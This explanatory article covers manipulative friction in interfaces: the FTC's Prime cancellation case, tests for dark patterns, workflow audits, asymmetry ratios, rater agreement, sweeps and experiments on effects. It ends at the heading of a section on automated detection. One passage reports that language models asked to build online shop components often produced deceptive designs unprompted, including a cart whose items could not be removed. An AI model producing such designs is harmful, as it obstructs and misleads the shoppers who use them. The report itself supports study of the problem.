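# Detecting manipulative friction in interfaces and agents optimized by AI

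## What makes friction in an interface manipulative?

Friction is the time, steps, effort or confusion involved in completing an action in an interface. Some of it protects people from mistakes and fraud. But companies can also gain from friction when it hinders an action that costs them money, such as cancelling a subscription, claiming a refund or refusing to share personal data. Designers, researchers and regulators have studied such interfaces since about 2010, mostly under the name "dark patterns", and they now also study interfaces that software writes or adjusts.

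Amazon Prime, the retailer's paid membership, is a well-documented example. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over it in 2023. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), a customer could join with one or two clicks, but cancelling on the website took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options in total. The member first had to open an account menu and find the eleventh link in its third column. The "End Membership" button then opened a cancellation process instead of ending the membership. Amazon had named this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. The first page showed the member's "journey with Prime", with links to deals, films and music that led out of the process. The second offered other payment plans. The third had five options, and only the last, at the bottom of the page,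 ended the membership immediately. By then the member had seen the option "Remind Me Later" four times. On a phone, cancelling took eight pages and eight clicks. Amazon launched the process in 2016 and left it largely unchanged in the United States until about April 2023.

These are allegations. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law to file a complaint. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, and its spokesman said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025).

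### Protective and manipulative friction

When a bank makes a customer confirm a large transfer, the extra step catches mistyped amounts. A cooling-off period gives a buyer time to think away from the salesman. An identity check before a change of payout account keeps a thief from redirecting the money. All of these slow people down, but most people would accept the delay if someone explained it.

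Friction is manipulative when it works against the user's own aim, benefits the company, and has no protective purpose that justifies its size. The last condition matters most because the same device can be manipulative or legitimate. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) lists "time-delayed account deletion", in which the service starts to delete an account only after a cool-off period, among the patterns that obstruct users. Yet that delay would also give someone time to save an account that an intruder had tried to delete. A day or two might be enough for that, but a delay of several months, during which the company goes on using the data, would be hard to justify as protection against intruders.

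### Dark patterns and sludge

According to *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026), the British designer Harry Brignull registered the website darkpatterns.org on 28 July 2010. He used the term "dark patterns" for tricks in websites and apps that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". The Prime case closely fits one entry in his catalogue, the "roach motel", a situation that is easy to get into and hard to get out of.

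Brignull himself and many others now prefer the term "deceptive design" to "dark patterns". *Theorizing Deception* (2024) gives two reasons for the change: "dark" is less accurate than "deceptive", and it is also a common word for skin colour. Gray and colleagues kept the older term because no substitute covers both coercive and deceptive designs. The distinction matters for friction because an obstructive design can be entirely truthful, as Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021) pointed out in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*. For example, a company may state plainly on its website that it accepts cancellations only by telephone, during office hours. People still fail to cancel, even though nobody has deceived them. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) covers designs that "covertly or overtly" make people do what they would not otherwise do. A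 workable definition has to be about as broad: a dark pattern is an interface design that deceives, pressures or obstructs users to the company's benefit.

The behavioural economists Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein were already known for the "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan by default. Around 2018 to 2020 they began to write about "sludge", which Mathur and colleagues summarise as excessive or unjustified friction that takes people's time or money and may keep them from goods and services they need. Sludge occurs in public services as well as in business, and it doesn't have to benefit anyone. A forty-page benefits form is sludge even if no official gains from it. A dark pattern does require a beneficiary, so manipulative friction is only the sludge from which a company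 profits at the user's expense.

### Five strategies, and obstruction in particular

By 2022 the catalogues had multiplied, and regulators had begun to coin their own names for patterns that researchers had already described. Gray and colleagues merged 262 entries from academics', practitioners' and regulators' lists into one ontology, a structured vocabulary with fixed relations between terms. Its three levels are five general strategies, 25 "meso-level" patterns that are each a particular approach to manipulation, and 35 "low-level" patterns concrete enough that a person or a program might be able to spot them on a screen.

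Four of the strategies need only an example each:

- Sneaking hides or delays information, as when a fee first appears on the last page of a checkout.
- Interface interference favours one option visually, with a bright button for "accept" and a grey link for "decline".
- Forced action makes people do something extra to get what they came for, such as registering an account to buy one item.
- Social engineering exploits social pressure and common biases. A countdown clock that resets when it reaches zero belongs here.

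Obstruction is the strategy closest to manipulative friction. Gray and colleagues define it as impeding a user's task so that it becomes "more difficult than it inherently needs to be", which dissuades the user from completing it. They divide obstruction into three types. Roach motels make an action harder to reverse than to take. Examples include accounts that their owners cannot delete and help pages whose links lead nowhere. "Creating barriers" means complicating a task the interface ought to support. For example, a shop may stop visitors from copying product names so that they cannot easily compare prices, or a game may sell everything in a made-up currency that hides the real cost. "Adding steps" means demanding more interaction than the task technically requires, typically through a "privacy maze" that scatters a setting over many pages.

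The categories overlap in practice. As the FTC described it, the Prime cancellation process was a roach motel with added steps, and it also used other strategies, placing warning icons beside the options to leave and repeating offers the member had already passed over.

### Four tests

A catalogue helps to name a design, but it helps little with a design that nobody has catalogued or one with a respectable excuse. Definitions do not settle the question either. Mathur and colleagues compared 19 definitions from scholarship, regulators' reports and legislation and found no element common to all. Ten mentioned neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user. The researchers concluded that the field has several related concerns rather than a single one. *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act* (Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight design factors for deciding when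 a pattern violates a user's autonomy. Four tests recur in the literature, and each has a weakness that another can partly cover.

Asymmetry is the easiest test to apply. An auditor counts the steps needed to enter an arrangement and to leave it, or to accept and to refuse, and compares the two. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, uses this comparison in a pattern it calls "longer than necessary", where protecting one's data takes more steps than giving it up. The comparison yields a number, which makes it attractive as evidence. However, some actions deserve more care than their opposites. Deleting ten years of photographs, for example, should probably take longer than opening the account that holds them. Other actions, such as claiming a refund, have no obvious counterpart to compare them with.

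Another test is whether the interface violates what the user could reasonably expect. Gray and colleagues describe every meso-level pattern as subverting an expectation, such as the expectation that a task will take as few steps as it technically needs. But expectations adapt. If every gym requires a letter to cancel, members will come to expect it. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) avoids this problem by replacing the individual's expectation with a written standard for what a given function should do. Under such a standard, a subscription includes a working way to end it. A dark pattern occurs when the product lacks part of the standard function and the difference benefits the designer or owner to the user's detriment. Someone still has to write the standard, and companies will want to influence it.

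The third test requires the critic to name the harm and explain how the design produces it. Mathur and colleagues distinguish financial loss, loss of privacy and cognitive burden (wasted time, energy and attention). They link these harms by describing how a tiring process pushes busy people towards the easiest option, which is the one that suits the company. In the Prime case, the FTC alleged that some members started cancelling, didn't finish, and then used no Prime service for thirty days, though the public version of the complaint redacts how many. A reminder of the benefits is unlikely to have persuaded these members to stay. Harm has to be measured against a baseline, however, and Mathur and colleagues concede that the right one is difficult to establish, since preferences shift and all marketing shapes them to some degree.

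The last test is purpose. Friction passes if it protects the user or serves some other legitimate end, and is no greater than that end requires. US law similarly weighs injury against "countervailing benefits". The FTC accepted that Amazon had designed the Iliad process to tell members which benefits they would lose and which other payment options they had. Some members were probably glad to learn of a cheaper plan. But all of this could have fit on one page, and a fourth "Remind Me Later" option added no information. The agency also alleged that Amazon employees had developed simpler versions and that the responsible executives did not adopt them. A workable alternative with less friction is probably the best evidence an investigator can find that the friction is disproportionate.

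### A hard case: proving who you are

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a copy of the data it holds on her, and the shop first demands a scan of her passport. The ontology has no entry for identity checks, and the shop can reasonably argue that sending her address and purchase history to an impostor would harm her.

The passport check fails the asymmetry test because she opened the account with an email address and a password. That result means little, though, since opening an account doesn't expose anyone's history. A fairer comparison is with other actions that carry the same risk. If anyone who logs in can already see her address and past orders, requiring a passport scan does little to protect that information.

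Her expectations support the same conclusion. Gray and colleagues describe a pattern called "forced communication or disclosure", which breaks the expectation that a system will request only the information it needs for the task. The shop's request for a passport seems to break that expectation. The shop has never seen her passport, so a scan would show that a person of that name exists but would do little to show that the person owns the account. A code sent to the registered email address would show that better.

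The harm is that the customer must hand over a sensitive document to learn what the shop already knows about her, and that some customers in her position will drop the request. The shop then saves the cost of answering it.

Identity checks are not inherently manipulative. A clinic that receives a request for medical records from an unfamiliar email address has good reason to ask for more than a code. The shop's purpose is also genuine, but it demands more than that purpose requires, and the excess is manipulative friction. Other facts could change this verdict, such as whether the shop deletes the scan afterwards or rejects scans without explaining why. An auditor who recorded only that an identity check was present would miss nearly all the facts needed to judge it.

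### Why intent is a poor test

None of the four tests mentions the designer's intent. Eight of the 19 definitions that Mathur and colleagues compared do require it, and investigators can look for it where people design a screen by hand. For example, the FTC quoted a draft memorandum from late 2020 in which Amazon's own designers and researchers documented techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". Gray and colleagues nevertheless define dark patterns regardless of intent, and the case for doing so is much stronger when software helps choose the design.

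The simplest such method is the A/B test, in which a company assigns users at random to different versions of a screen, called variants, and compares what they do. Suppose half of the members who click "cancel" see one page and the other half see two. A month later, 30 per cent of the first group still subscribe, against 36 per cent of the second, so the company keeps the two-page variant. This can happen without anyone intending to trap members, and the company cannot tell from the result whether the extra members liked an offer on the second page or gave up trying to cancel.

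An automated system set to increase an objective, here the number of subscribers who stay, will favour whichever variant does so, whether it persuades people or wears them out. According to the FTC, Amazon judged the Iliad process by the number of cancellations it prevented, a measure that doesn't distinguish subscribers who were persuaded to stay from those who gave up on cancelling.

Large language models, which are programs that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also write the variants, including their code. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four such models build 1,080 parts of online shops, and 55.8 per cent of these contained at least one deceptive design. They did not request deception in any prompt. Some prompts included business goals such as "Maximize conversion rate" (the share of visitors who buy), while others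 included user-centred goals or no goals. One model produced a shopping cart from which customers could not remove anything, and it would be hard to say who intended that.

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that is given a goal and works towards it through a series of actions, such as opening pages, filling in forms and answering messages. A company might use an agent to handle cancellation requests in a chat, and a user might use one to try to cancel. Friction can work on agents too. *SusBench* (2025), a test of agents that operate websites, found that the dark patterns most effective at derailing agents resembled those most effective on people, in that both obscured the truth.

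A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent still has to exclude pages that are merely clumsy. Requiring that the company benefit from the friction excludes most of them. A confusing checkout loses sales, so the company has a reason to fix it, while a confusing cancellation page makes money for as long as it stays up. An automated system that keeps the cancellation page because it makes money has selected the friction for its effect, much as a designer might do deliberately. This is optimized friction, meaning friction that an automated system chooses or adjusts because it raises the system's objective, whether or not anyone intended it. A memo showing intent may still help establish who is to blame, but one may not exist if software made the choice.

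## How do auditors measure friction by hand?

Auditors measure friction by carrying out a task from start to finish as a customer would, such as cancelling a subscription, and recording every step. This is called a workflow audit. Screenshots of individual pages can miss most of the friction. In the Prime case, for example, much of the burden came from finding where to start the cancellation and getting from one page to the next.

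### Walking through a task

*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) describes a manual audit in enough detail for others to copy it. Californians have a legal right to see what data brokers hold on them, and the researchers examined how brokers handle these requests. Data brokers are companies that trade in personal information, usually about people who have never dealt with them. The researchers drew 100 websites at random from 456 belonging to brokers on the state's register. One annotator went through the request process on all 100 sites with real personal data, working from California in case sites blocked visitors from elsewhere or showed them different pages. The audit was partly meant to provide a human benchmark for an AI agent that would do the same job.

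The annotator started every visit at the link in the register, looked for the privacy policy, read it for instructions, and then worked through any online form to reveal its fields, options and identity checks. The annotator recorded the screen throughout, saved a full-page screenshot at each stage, and commented aloud so that the team could judge the site later.

The annotator never submitted a request, because the team did not want to burden the brokers. The audit therefore missed anything a broker does after receiving one, such as asking for more identification. An audit of cancellation should continue at least until the company confirms that the subscription has ended, and preferably until the next billing date passes without a charge.

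The auditor also has to fix the starting state. For a subscription, the auditor records whether the test account (one that the auditor creates or controls) is new or several years old, its plan, and whether the auditor is already logged in. The auditor also records the country, language, device and date, then changes one of these conditions at a time and repeats the task. For example, cancelling Prime took more clicks on a phone than on the website.

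Auditors usually count pages, clicks, form fields, minutes and channel changes, which are points where the user has to leave the website for a phone call, a letter or a chat. Each measure needs a rule for what counts. If one auditor counts closing a pop-up as a click and another does not, their totals will differ for the same site.

Auditors should also record their first attempt separately from the shortest route. The FTC's click count for the Prime website is the minimum for someone who already knows where the cancellation link is. A member who has never cancelled before must search for it, and an auditor can search as a newcomer only once per site.

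### The asymmetry ratio

To turn the counts into a measure of asymmetry, an auditor can divide one by the other:

asymmetry ratio = cost of leaving ÷ cost of joining

A ratio of 1 means that leaving costs as much as joining. Take an invented streaming service that lets people join online but makes them telephone to complete a cancellation:

| Measure | Joining | Leaving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
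| Pages | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Clicks | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Form fields | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Channel changes | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Minutes | 4 | 22 | 5.5 |

Leaving takes half as many form fields as joining but more than five times as long, so the company and a critic could each cite an accurate ratio that supports their side. The channel change, probably the worst part of the process, has no ratio because joining involves no channel changes and the calculation would require dividing by zero. An auditor who publishes a single ratio should therefore publish the raw counts with it.

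The ratio also depends on how hard it is to join. Opening a bank account may take forty minutes because the bank has to check the customer's identity. If closing the account by telephone also takes forty minutes, the ratio is 1, which looks acceptable even though the bank already knows the customer and could probably close the account in five minutes. Here a neutral baseline, a plain version of the closing task, is a better comparison than joining. Surkin (2024), who opened and cancelled free trials at ten subscription services for an undergraduate thesis, compared differences in time and steps. Differences are useful because a ratio doesn't show scale. Going from one minute to five and from ten minutes to fifty both give a ratio of 5, but the first adds four minutes and the second adds forty.

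Step counts can also mislead because they treat every step as equal. Suppose two services each take four clicks to join. One takes eight easy clicks to leave, so the ratio of steps to leave to steps to join is 2. The other takes two clicks and a phone call during office hours, which makes three steps and a ratio of 0.75. By this measure the second service is easier to leave than to join, but someone who works during those hours or can't use a phone may be unable to leave.

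Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2024) found steps like this in *Staying at the Roach Motel*, a study of subscription and cancellation flows on popular news websites in four countries. Some sites made subscribers type a set phrase or call a representative before they could cancel. Many of the sign-up flows also failed to adequately disclose that the charge would recur. That omission also distorts the ratio, because adding a page to explain the charge would slow sign-up and lower the ratio without making it easier to leave.

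### Scoring every step

One remedy is to score each step separately, as some governments do when they audit their own services. In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein proposed that firms and public institutions regularly catalogue the burdens their sludge imposes. The Australian state of New South Wales turned this idea into a method that its officials had used in more than 110 audits by 2025.

The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating 'sludge'* (2021) describes a method in which auditors estimate how long a process takes and what that time costs the customer and the government, and rate each step on a set of "sludge scales". As the OECD's *Spotting the sludge* describes the method, a team first lists every action a person takes, from finding the service to getting a result, then scores each action against criteria written for that type of action, such as gathering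 documents or navigating a website.

The scoring is meant to capture burdens that timing a task would miss. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024) lists the burdens of searching for information, deciding between unclear options, understanding what a form requires, and feeling stressed or stigmatised. In an American rental assistance programme, researchers replaced a statement that staff would determine whether applicants were eligible with an offer of staff's help in determining this. That edit would not have changed a count of clicks and fields, but changes of this kind increased take-up among Black households.

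Counting only the fields in a form can show an increase in friction when a change has reduced it. The NSW education authority added a question to its application for teacher accreditation because applicants kept making the same mistake. Avoiding that mistake now saves applicants more than a day, according to the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Sludge Academy paves the way to better government services*.

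Galassi and Owers, in *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, describe another way to find a baseline. Ten government teams audited their complaint processes at the same time and compared the time taken at common points, such as submitting the form and waiting for an answer. The times varied widely, so a slow team could learn from a faster one or decide that the extra time was justified. An auditor could compare ten streaming services the same way. But if all ten made cancelling slow, the comparison would make the delay look normal.

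Galassi and Owers also illustrate why familiarity is a problem for auditors. Owers runs Heritage NSW, the agency that protects the state's historic places. One of her staff, from a different team, tried to nominate an item for the State Heritage Register and found the process nearly impossible to navigate, despite having better access to information than the public. The agency had mixed its audit teams so that people would examine processes they did not run.

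Unlike someone investigating a company from outside, these auditors can see the back office, where much of the waiting starts. They also generally want people to finish the process. A company that profits from unfinished cancellations could map its own process the same way to decide which step to keep.

### When raters disagree

Two auditors with the same rules should count the same clicks, but they may disagree about whether a step is reasonable. Sun and colleagues had annotators judge whether the interface in each recording violated reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity and, if so, how it impeded the request. In one of their examples, a privacy policy invites requests "via email or webform" but lists no email address there. Whether the right label is "hidden information" or "conflicting information" depends on whether the address appears elsewhere in the document, so a rater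 who reads less thoroughly may miss it and choose the wrong label.

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement is luck. If both raters pass nearly every site, they will agree on most of them even if they flag the rest at random. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

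Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share to expect if each rater kept to their own overall rate of flagging but chose the cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 cancellation flows:

| | B: obstructive | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: obstructive | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| A: acceptable | 15 | 55 | 70 |
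| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The raters agree on 25 + 55 = 80 flows, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would flag a flow 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 per cent of the time and both would pass it 0.70 × 0.60 = 42 per cent of the time, so pₑ is 0.54. Kappa is then 0.26 / 0.46, or about 0.57, which is "moderate" by a widely used rule of thumb. Rater B flagged fifteen flows that A accepted, while A flagged only five that B accepted, so B probably has a lower threshold and the two need a clearer rule.

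Kappa can be much lower with the same raw agreement. If each rater flags ten flows but never the same ones, they still agree on 80 of the 100, all of which both accepted. Chance alone would give 82 per cent agreement, so kappa is about −0.11. A report of "80 per cent agreement" would hide the fact that the raters did not agree on any case of obstruction.

Raters with a high kappa can still be wrong, because people who learned from the same examples can share the same blind spots. When both raters watch one person's recording, their agreement doesn't show whether a second visitor would have seen the same pages. The raters' shared list of patterns can also be incomplete. The four designers who labelled shop components for Chen and colleagues used Gray's ontology, but they also identified a pattern that was new to them, "no way back", in more than 30 components.

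### Sweeps

In a sweep, many authorities check a large number of services within a short period, using common questions. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network's *GPEN Sweep 2024* (2024) covered 899 websites and 111 apps. Between 29 January and 2 February 2024, staff from 26 privacy authorities visited them using a questionnaire coordinated by Canada's privacy commissioner. They tried to make privacy choices, find privacy information, log out and delete accounts.

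They found at least one deceptive design on 97 per cent of the sites and apps. Privacy policies account for much of that figure, since 89 per cent of them were longer than 3,000 words or hard to understand. Long policies are a problem, but legal requirements may explain part of their length, and a long policy is quite different from an obstructive cancellation process.

The sweepers met obstruction in 39 per cent of their interactions, most often when they tried to delete an account. In 55 per cent of cases they could not find the option to delete. Where they did find it, 27 per cent of services required an inconvenient step, such as a lengthy form or a written request. Nine per cent of services required more personal information to delete an account than to create one. On websites, 76 per cent of sweepers could find the privacy policy within two clicks, but only 44 per cent could on apps.

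When an auditor cannot find an option, the search has no click count, so an average over only the successful searches will make a service look easier to use than it is. However, the visits were brief, and auditors might have found some of the missing options if they had searched longer.

ICPEN, the consumer authorities' network, ran a parallel sweep of subscription services in 2024. The 27 participating authorities examined 642 traders and found at least one possible dark pattern at about 76 per cent of them, and two or more at about 67 per cent. The two networks asked different questions about different services, so the gap between 76 and 97 per cent does not mean that privacy choices are worse than subscriptions.

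Neither percentage is an estimate for the web as a whole. In the privacy sweep, each authority chose its own sectors, and two authorities may have visited versions of the same site. Adding more sites chosen in the same way would not solve these problems. Sun and colleagues drew 100 brokers at random, which supports a more reliable estimate, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, but only for brokers on California's register that have working websites.

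A sweep also cannot measure how many people gave up because of an obstacle; that takes an experiment or the company's own records. And the sweepers saw only the pages that the companies served them. If a company shows a harder cancellation process to a random tenth of its customers, an auditor with one test account will miss it nine times out of ten, and would need 29 accounts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the company reserves the harder process for people who have subscribed for five years, an auditor using new accounts will not see it, however many they create.

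## How much does friction change what people do?

A workflow audit can show that cancelling takes eight pages, but not how many people gave up because of them. Some people who stop halfway through cancelling have changed their minds, and some designs that look manipulative have little effect. Comparing companies is also inconclusive. If subscribers stay longer with a service that is hard to leave, the reason may be the cancellation process or a better service.

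An A/B test against a neutral baseline avoids this problem, because the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in what they see. The effect is then:

effect = completion rate with the variant − completion rate with the baseline

Suppose 2,000 members ask to cancel a streaming service. Half see a page with one confirmation button, and 800 of them finish cancelling. The other half go through a four-page process, and 620 finish. The longer process lowers the completion rate from 80 to 62 per cent, an effect of −18 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −22 to −14 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

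Each rate has to be calculated over everyone in the group. If only 650 of 1,000 members reach the fourth and last page and 620 of them confirm, the company can truthfully report that 95 per cent of members who reached that page cancelled, but this leaves out the 350 who never got there.

### Making it harder to say no

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports this kind of comparison with about 2,000 Americans from an online survey panel. Participants answered questions about privacy and were then offered a data protection plan, free at first and with a monthly fee later. The control group could accept or decline on one screen. In the mild condition, the screen recommended accepting, and to decline, people had to open "other options" and choose an answer saying that they did not want to protect their data. In the aggressive condition, they also had to sit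 through timed screens about identity theft before they could finish declining.

| Condition | Accepted the plan | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | |
| Mild | 25.8% | +14.5 points |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | +30.6 points |

Friction accounts for only part of these large differences, because both conditions also used loaded wording. When the researchers tested techniques separately in a second experiment, obstruction was among the most effective, along with hidden information and trick questions.

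According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers took no payments and explained this at the end. This made the choice more realistic than an imaginary purchase. But survey firms pay panel members to finish, so a forced wait may wear them down faster than it would a customer dealing with her own account. Participants also had no chance to notice a charge on a bank statement later and cancel, so the experiment measures how many people sign up under pressure rather than how much they would eventually have paid. Companies can run such tests on their own customers with real money, but outsiders seldom see the results unless a court obtains them.

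Participants with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild version. Later research gives little support for a general rule that friction mainly works on less educated people. Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026), in *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, found that significant correlations with personal characteristics such as age were uncommon. Dark patterns consistently changed behaviour in the experiments they reviewed, but the size of the effect varied widely. Outside interventions to protect users mostly failed.

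### One missing button

Researchers can study smaller changes during ordinary browsing by using consent notices, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that placed these notices over the websites they visited. Each person saw each of eight designs four times.

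In one comparison the researchers removed the "reject all" button from the first page, so that refusing meant opening another page. Acceptance rose by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the website (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 29) and by 23 when it appeared as a banner. Few participants went looking for the option to refuse, and about 93 per cent of all interactions in the study ended on the first page.

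In the same experiment, people who answered a banner accepted at about the same rate as people who answered a notice that blocked the website until they responded, although the blocking notice looks more coercive. In the versions without a refusal button, the estimated difference was 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from −5 to +8, so a modest effect remains possible. However, people ignored the banner 106 times and the blocking notice 28 times, a difference the experimenters would have missed if they had recorded only the answers.

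The sample of 40 people was small, and most of them were young and university-educated, recruited largely through a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that a less expert public might do worse. All 1,280 answers came from these 40 people, so they are much less informative than answers from 1,280 different people. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes larger experiments, with more than 80,000 users, in which highlighting an option, preselecting it, or placing the notice at the lower left of the screen influenced users' decisions relatively strongly.

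Habit complicates all of these results. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a warning from an earlier survey of the field that years of notices without a real choice have taught people to click "accept". In one experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most of the 228 participants accepted every request, whether or not the design steered them towards it. When the researchers reversed the design to obstruct acceptance, more people refused. Obstruction could therefore affect these decisions, but it had little room to increase acceptance. When most people already accept, a null result is weak evidence that a design is harmless.

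### Paying for months without deciding to

A subscription can cost someone money for years after a single click, which a short experiment cannot capture. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied these long-term costs using transaction data from a large American payment card network. A subscriber who does nothing normally keeps paying, but when a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the subscription usually ends unless she enters the new details. The replacement forces a decision at a moment that probably has little to do with how much she likes the service.

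The economists studied ten large subscription services, following subscribers whose payment cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. The services lost about 2 per cent of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, and about 8 per cent a month in the two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully on the new cards, which suggests that most cardholders had not switched to a different card and moved their subscriptions there.

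To turn this drop into an estimate of revenue, Einav and colleagues built a simple model. Each month a subscriber's value for the service changes a little. If she is paying attention, she cancels once the value falls below the price. If not, she pays for another month. The probability that she pays attention in a given month is λ, and the model treats it as 1 when the card is replaced. For someone who no longer wants the service and doesn't change her mind, the expected number of unwanted monthly payments is:

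(1 − λ) / λ

The average estimate of λ was 0.18, which gives about four and a half unwanted payments. The lowest, 0.045, gives about 21.

The economists then simulated what would happen if everyone paid attention every month. Inattention raised revenue by 87 per cent on average, with a range of 14 per cent at one service to 230 per cent at another. At the service with the 230 per cent increase, the average subscription would have lasted 3.9 months with full attention instead of 14.2. A service with the average increase would get nearly half its revenue from inattention.

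The same data fit a model in which subscribers always pay attention but find cancelling a hassle. In that model, the average increase in revenue is 120 per cent, so the overall estimate is that inertia roughly doubles revenue. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause, but their data cannot separate the two. Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, notes that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder helps someone who forgot, but someone who remembers every month and dreads the phone call needs an easier way to cancel. Asking subscribers for an active decision every six months would reduce the excess revenue by a little under half in either model.

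None of this measures the effect of an obstructive cancellation page. The economists did not compare cancellation processes, and people can forget a subscription that takes one click to end. Card replacement also adds friction to staying subscribed, so some people who dropped out may have wanted to stay. Of the accounts across the sample that stopped paying for two months or more, about 20 per cent later returned.

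### When customers see it coming

The doubling of revenue also assumes that the same people sign up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in 2018. They randomly offered trials that either renewed automatically into a paid subscription or ended unless the reader renewed. They also varied the length and price of the trial, and tracked subscriptions until April 2020.

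Automatic renewal made readers 35 per cent less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period. For several months afterwards, subscription rates were 20 to 38 per cent higher in the automatic-renewal group than in the other group. This advantage then faded, and after about a year it reversed. Over the whole period, automatic renewal produced 23 per cent fewer subscribers. These percentages describe a small minority of readers, since fewer than one in 200 subscribed at any point.

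If the newspaper had looked only at readers who took a trial, it would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because their conversion to a paid subscription of at least a month was 1,200 per cent higher with automatic renewal. That comparison leaves out readers put off by automatic renewal, including those who would later have subscribed on other terms.

Miller and colleagues attribute the lasting loss partly to "spite", a lower opinion of the newspaper after seeing the offer. Charging €0.99 for the trial instead of nothing had no comparable long-run effect. But the backlash did not clearly cost the newspaper money. Cumulative revenue remained about 2.5 cents per reader higher with automatic renewal, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16. A company focused on this year's revenue could still prefer automatic renewal.

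The experiment also varied a term that readers could see before they signed up. The newspaper told them about renewal and cancellation, and most of those prone to inertia seem to have anticipated it. Hidden obstruction may deter fewer people at sign-up than automatic renewal did here, because customers don't know about it. Mild friction may also avoid a backlash. In the data protection experiment, the aggressive design provoked a strong backlash and the mild design did not, even though the mild design more than doubled acceptance.

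### Persuaded or stuck?

A simple A/B test can show that retention rose, but not whether the company persuaded members or wore them out. Suppose a company adds a page with a half-price offer to its cancellation process and more members stay. It could find out why by testing four versions, with and without the discount, and with and without a working "cancel now" button on the first page. If the discount keeps members even when the button is beside it, they probably want the discount. If retention rises only when the button moves to a later page, the friction is causing the increase.

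Usage offers another check. At the newspaper, more than half of the readers who remained subscribed through automatic renewal did not visit the site in the two weeks after the trial. People whose trial renewed automatically were far more likely to be subscribers during that period than people whose trial had ended, but the two groups visited about equally often, so the extra subscriptions produced hardly any extra reading. However, two weeks is a short time, and usage is a poor guide to the value of some products, such as home alarms, which may be worth their fee even if they never go off.

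Later cancellations can help distinguish an offer people wanted from one that trapped them. All the additional full-price subscribers gained through automatic renewal eventually cancelled, so they probably hadn't grown to like the newspaper. Refund requests soon after a renewal date also suggest that people hadn't meant to renew. But if a company makes refunds difficult, few claims will succeed, so an auditor should also count attempts.

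To measure regret, researchers have to ask people about it. Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their own consent answers and asked whether these matched their ideal settings. Eleven disagreed to some degree and another eleven agreed only somewhat. Among those who saw a mismatch, the most common explanation was the interface. People may overstate how much they care about privacy when a researcher asks, so such answers are more convincing alongside a record of what they tried to do. Broad surveys are harder to interpret. CPRC (2024), an Australian consumer research centre, found that 75 per cent of Australians had had a negative experience when trying to cancel a subscription. That figure combines people who felt pressured with people who gave up and kept paying, although these harms are quite different.

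Completion rates also don't measure the burden on people who persevere. In the streaming example, 620 members got through the four-page process. If it took each of them six minutes longer than the plain page, they lost 62 hours in total, even though all of them would count as successful cancellations.

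## How well do automated tools detect manipulative friction?

Automated tools are fairly good at detecting friction on a single page, such as an unnecessary form field, but much less reliable when the friction depends on several pages together. Their main advantage is speed. Sun and colleagues labelled the request processes of 100 data brokers by hand between November 2025 and January 2026, and their AI agent then worked through the study's other 356 brokers in February.

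Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all real cases

A tool that flags every website has perfect recall and poor precision. Some researchers instead report accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right. Accuracy can mislead when the pattern is rare. If 5 sites in 100 obstruct cancellation, a tool that flags nothing is 95 per cent accurate.

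### Text and screenshots

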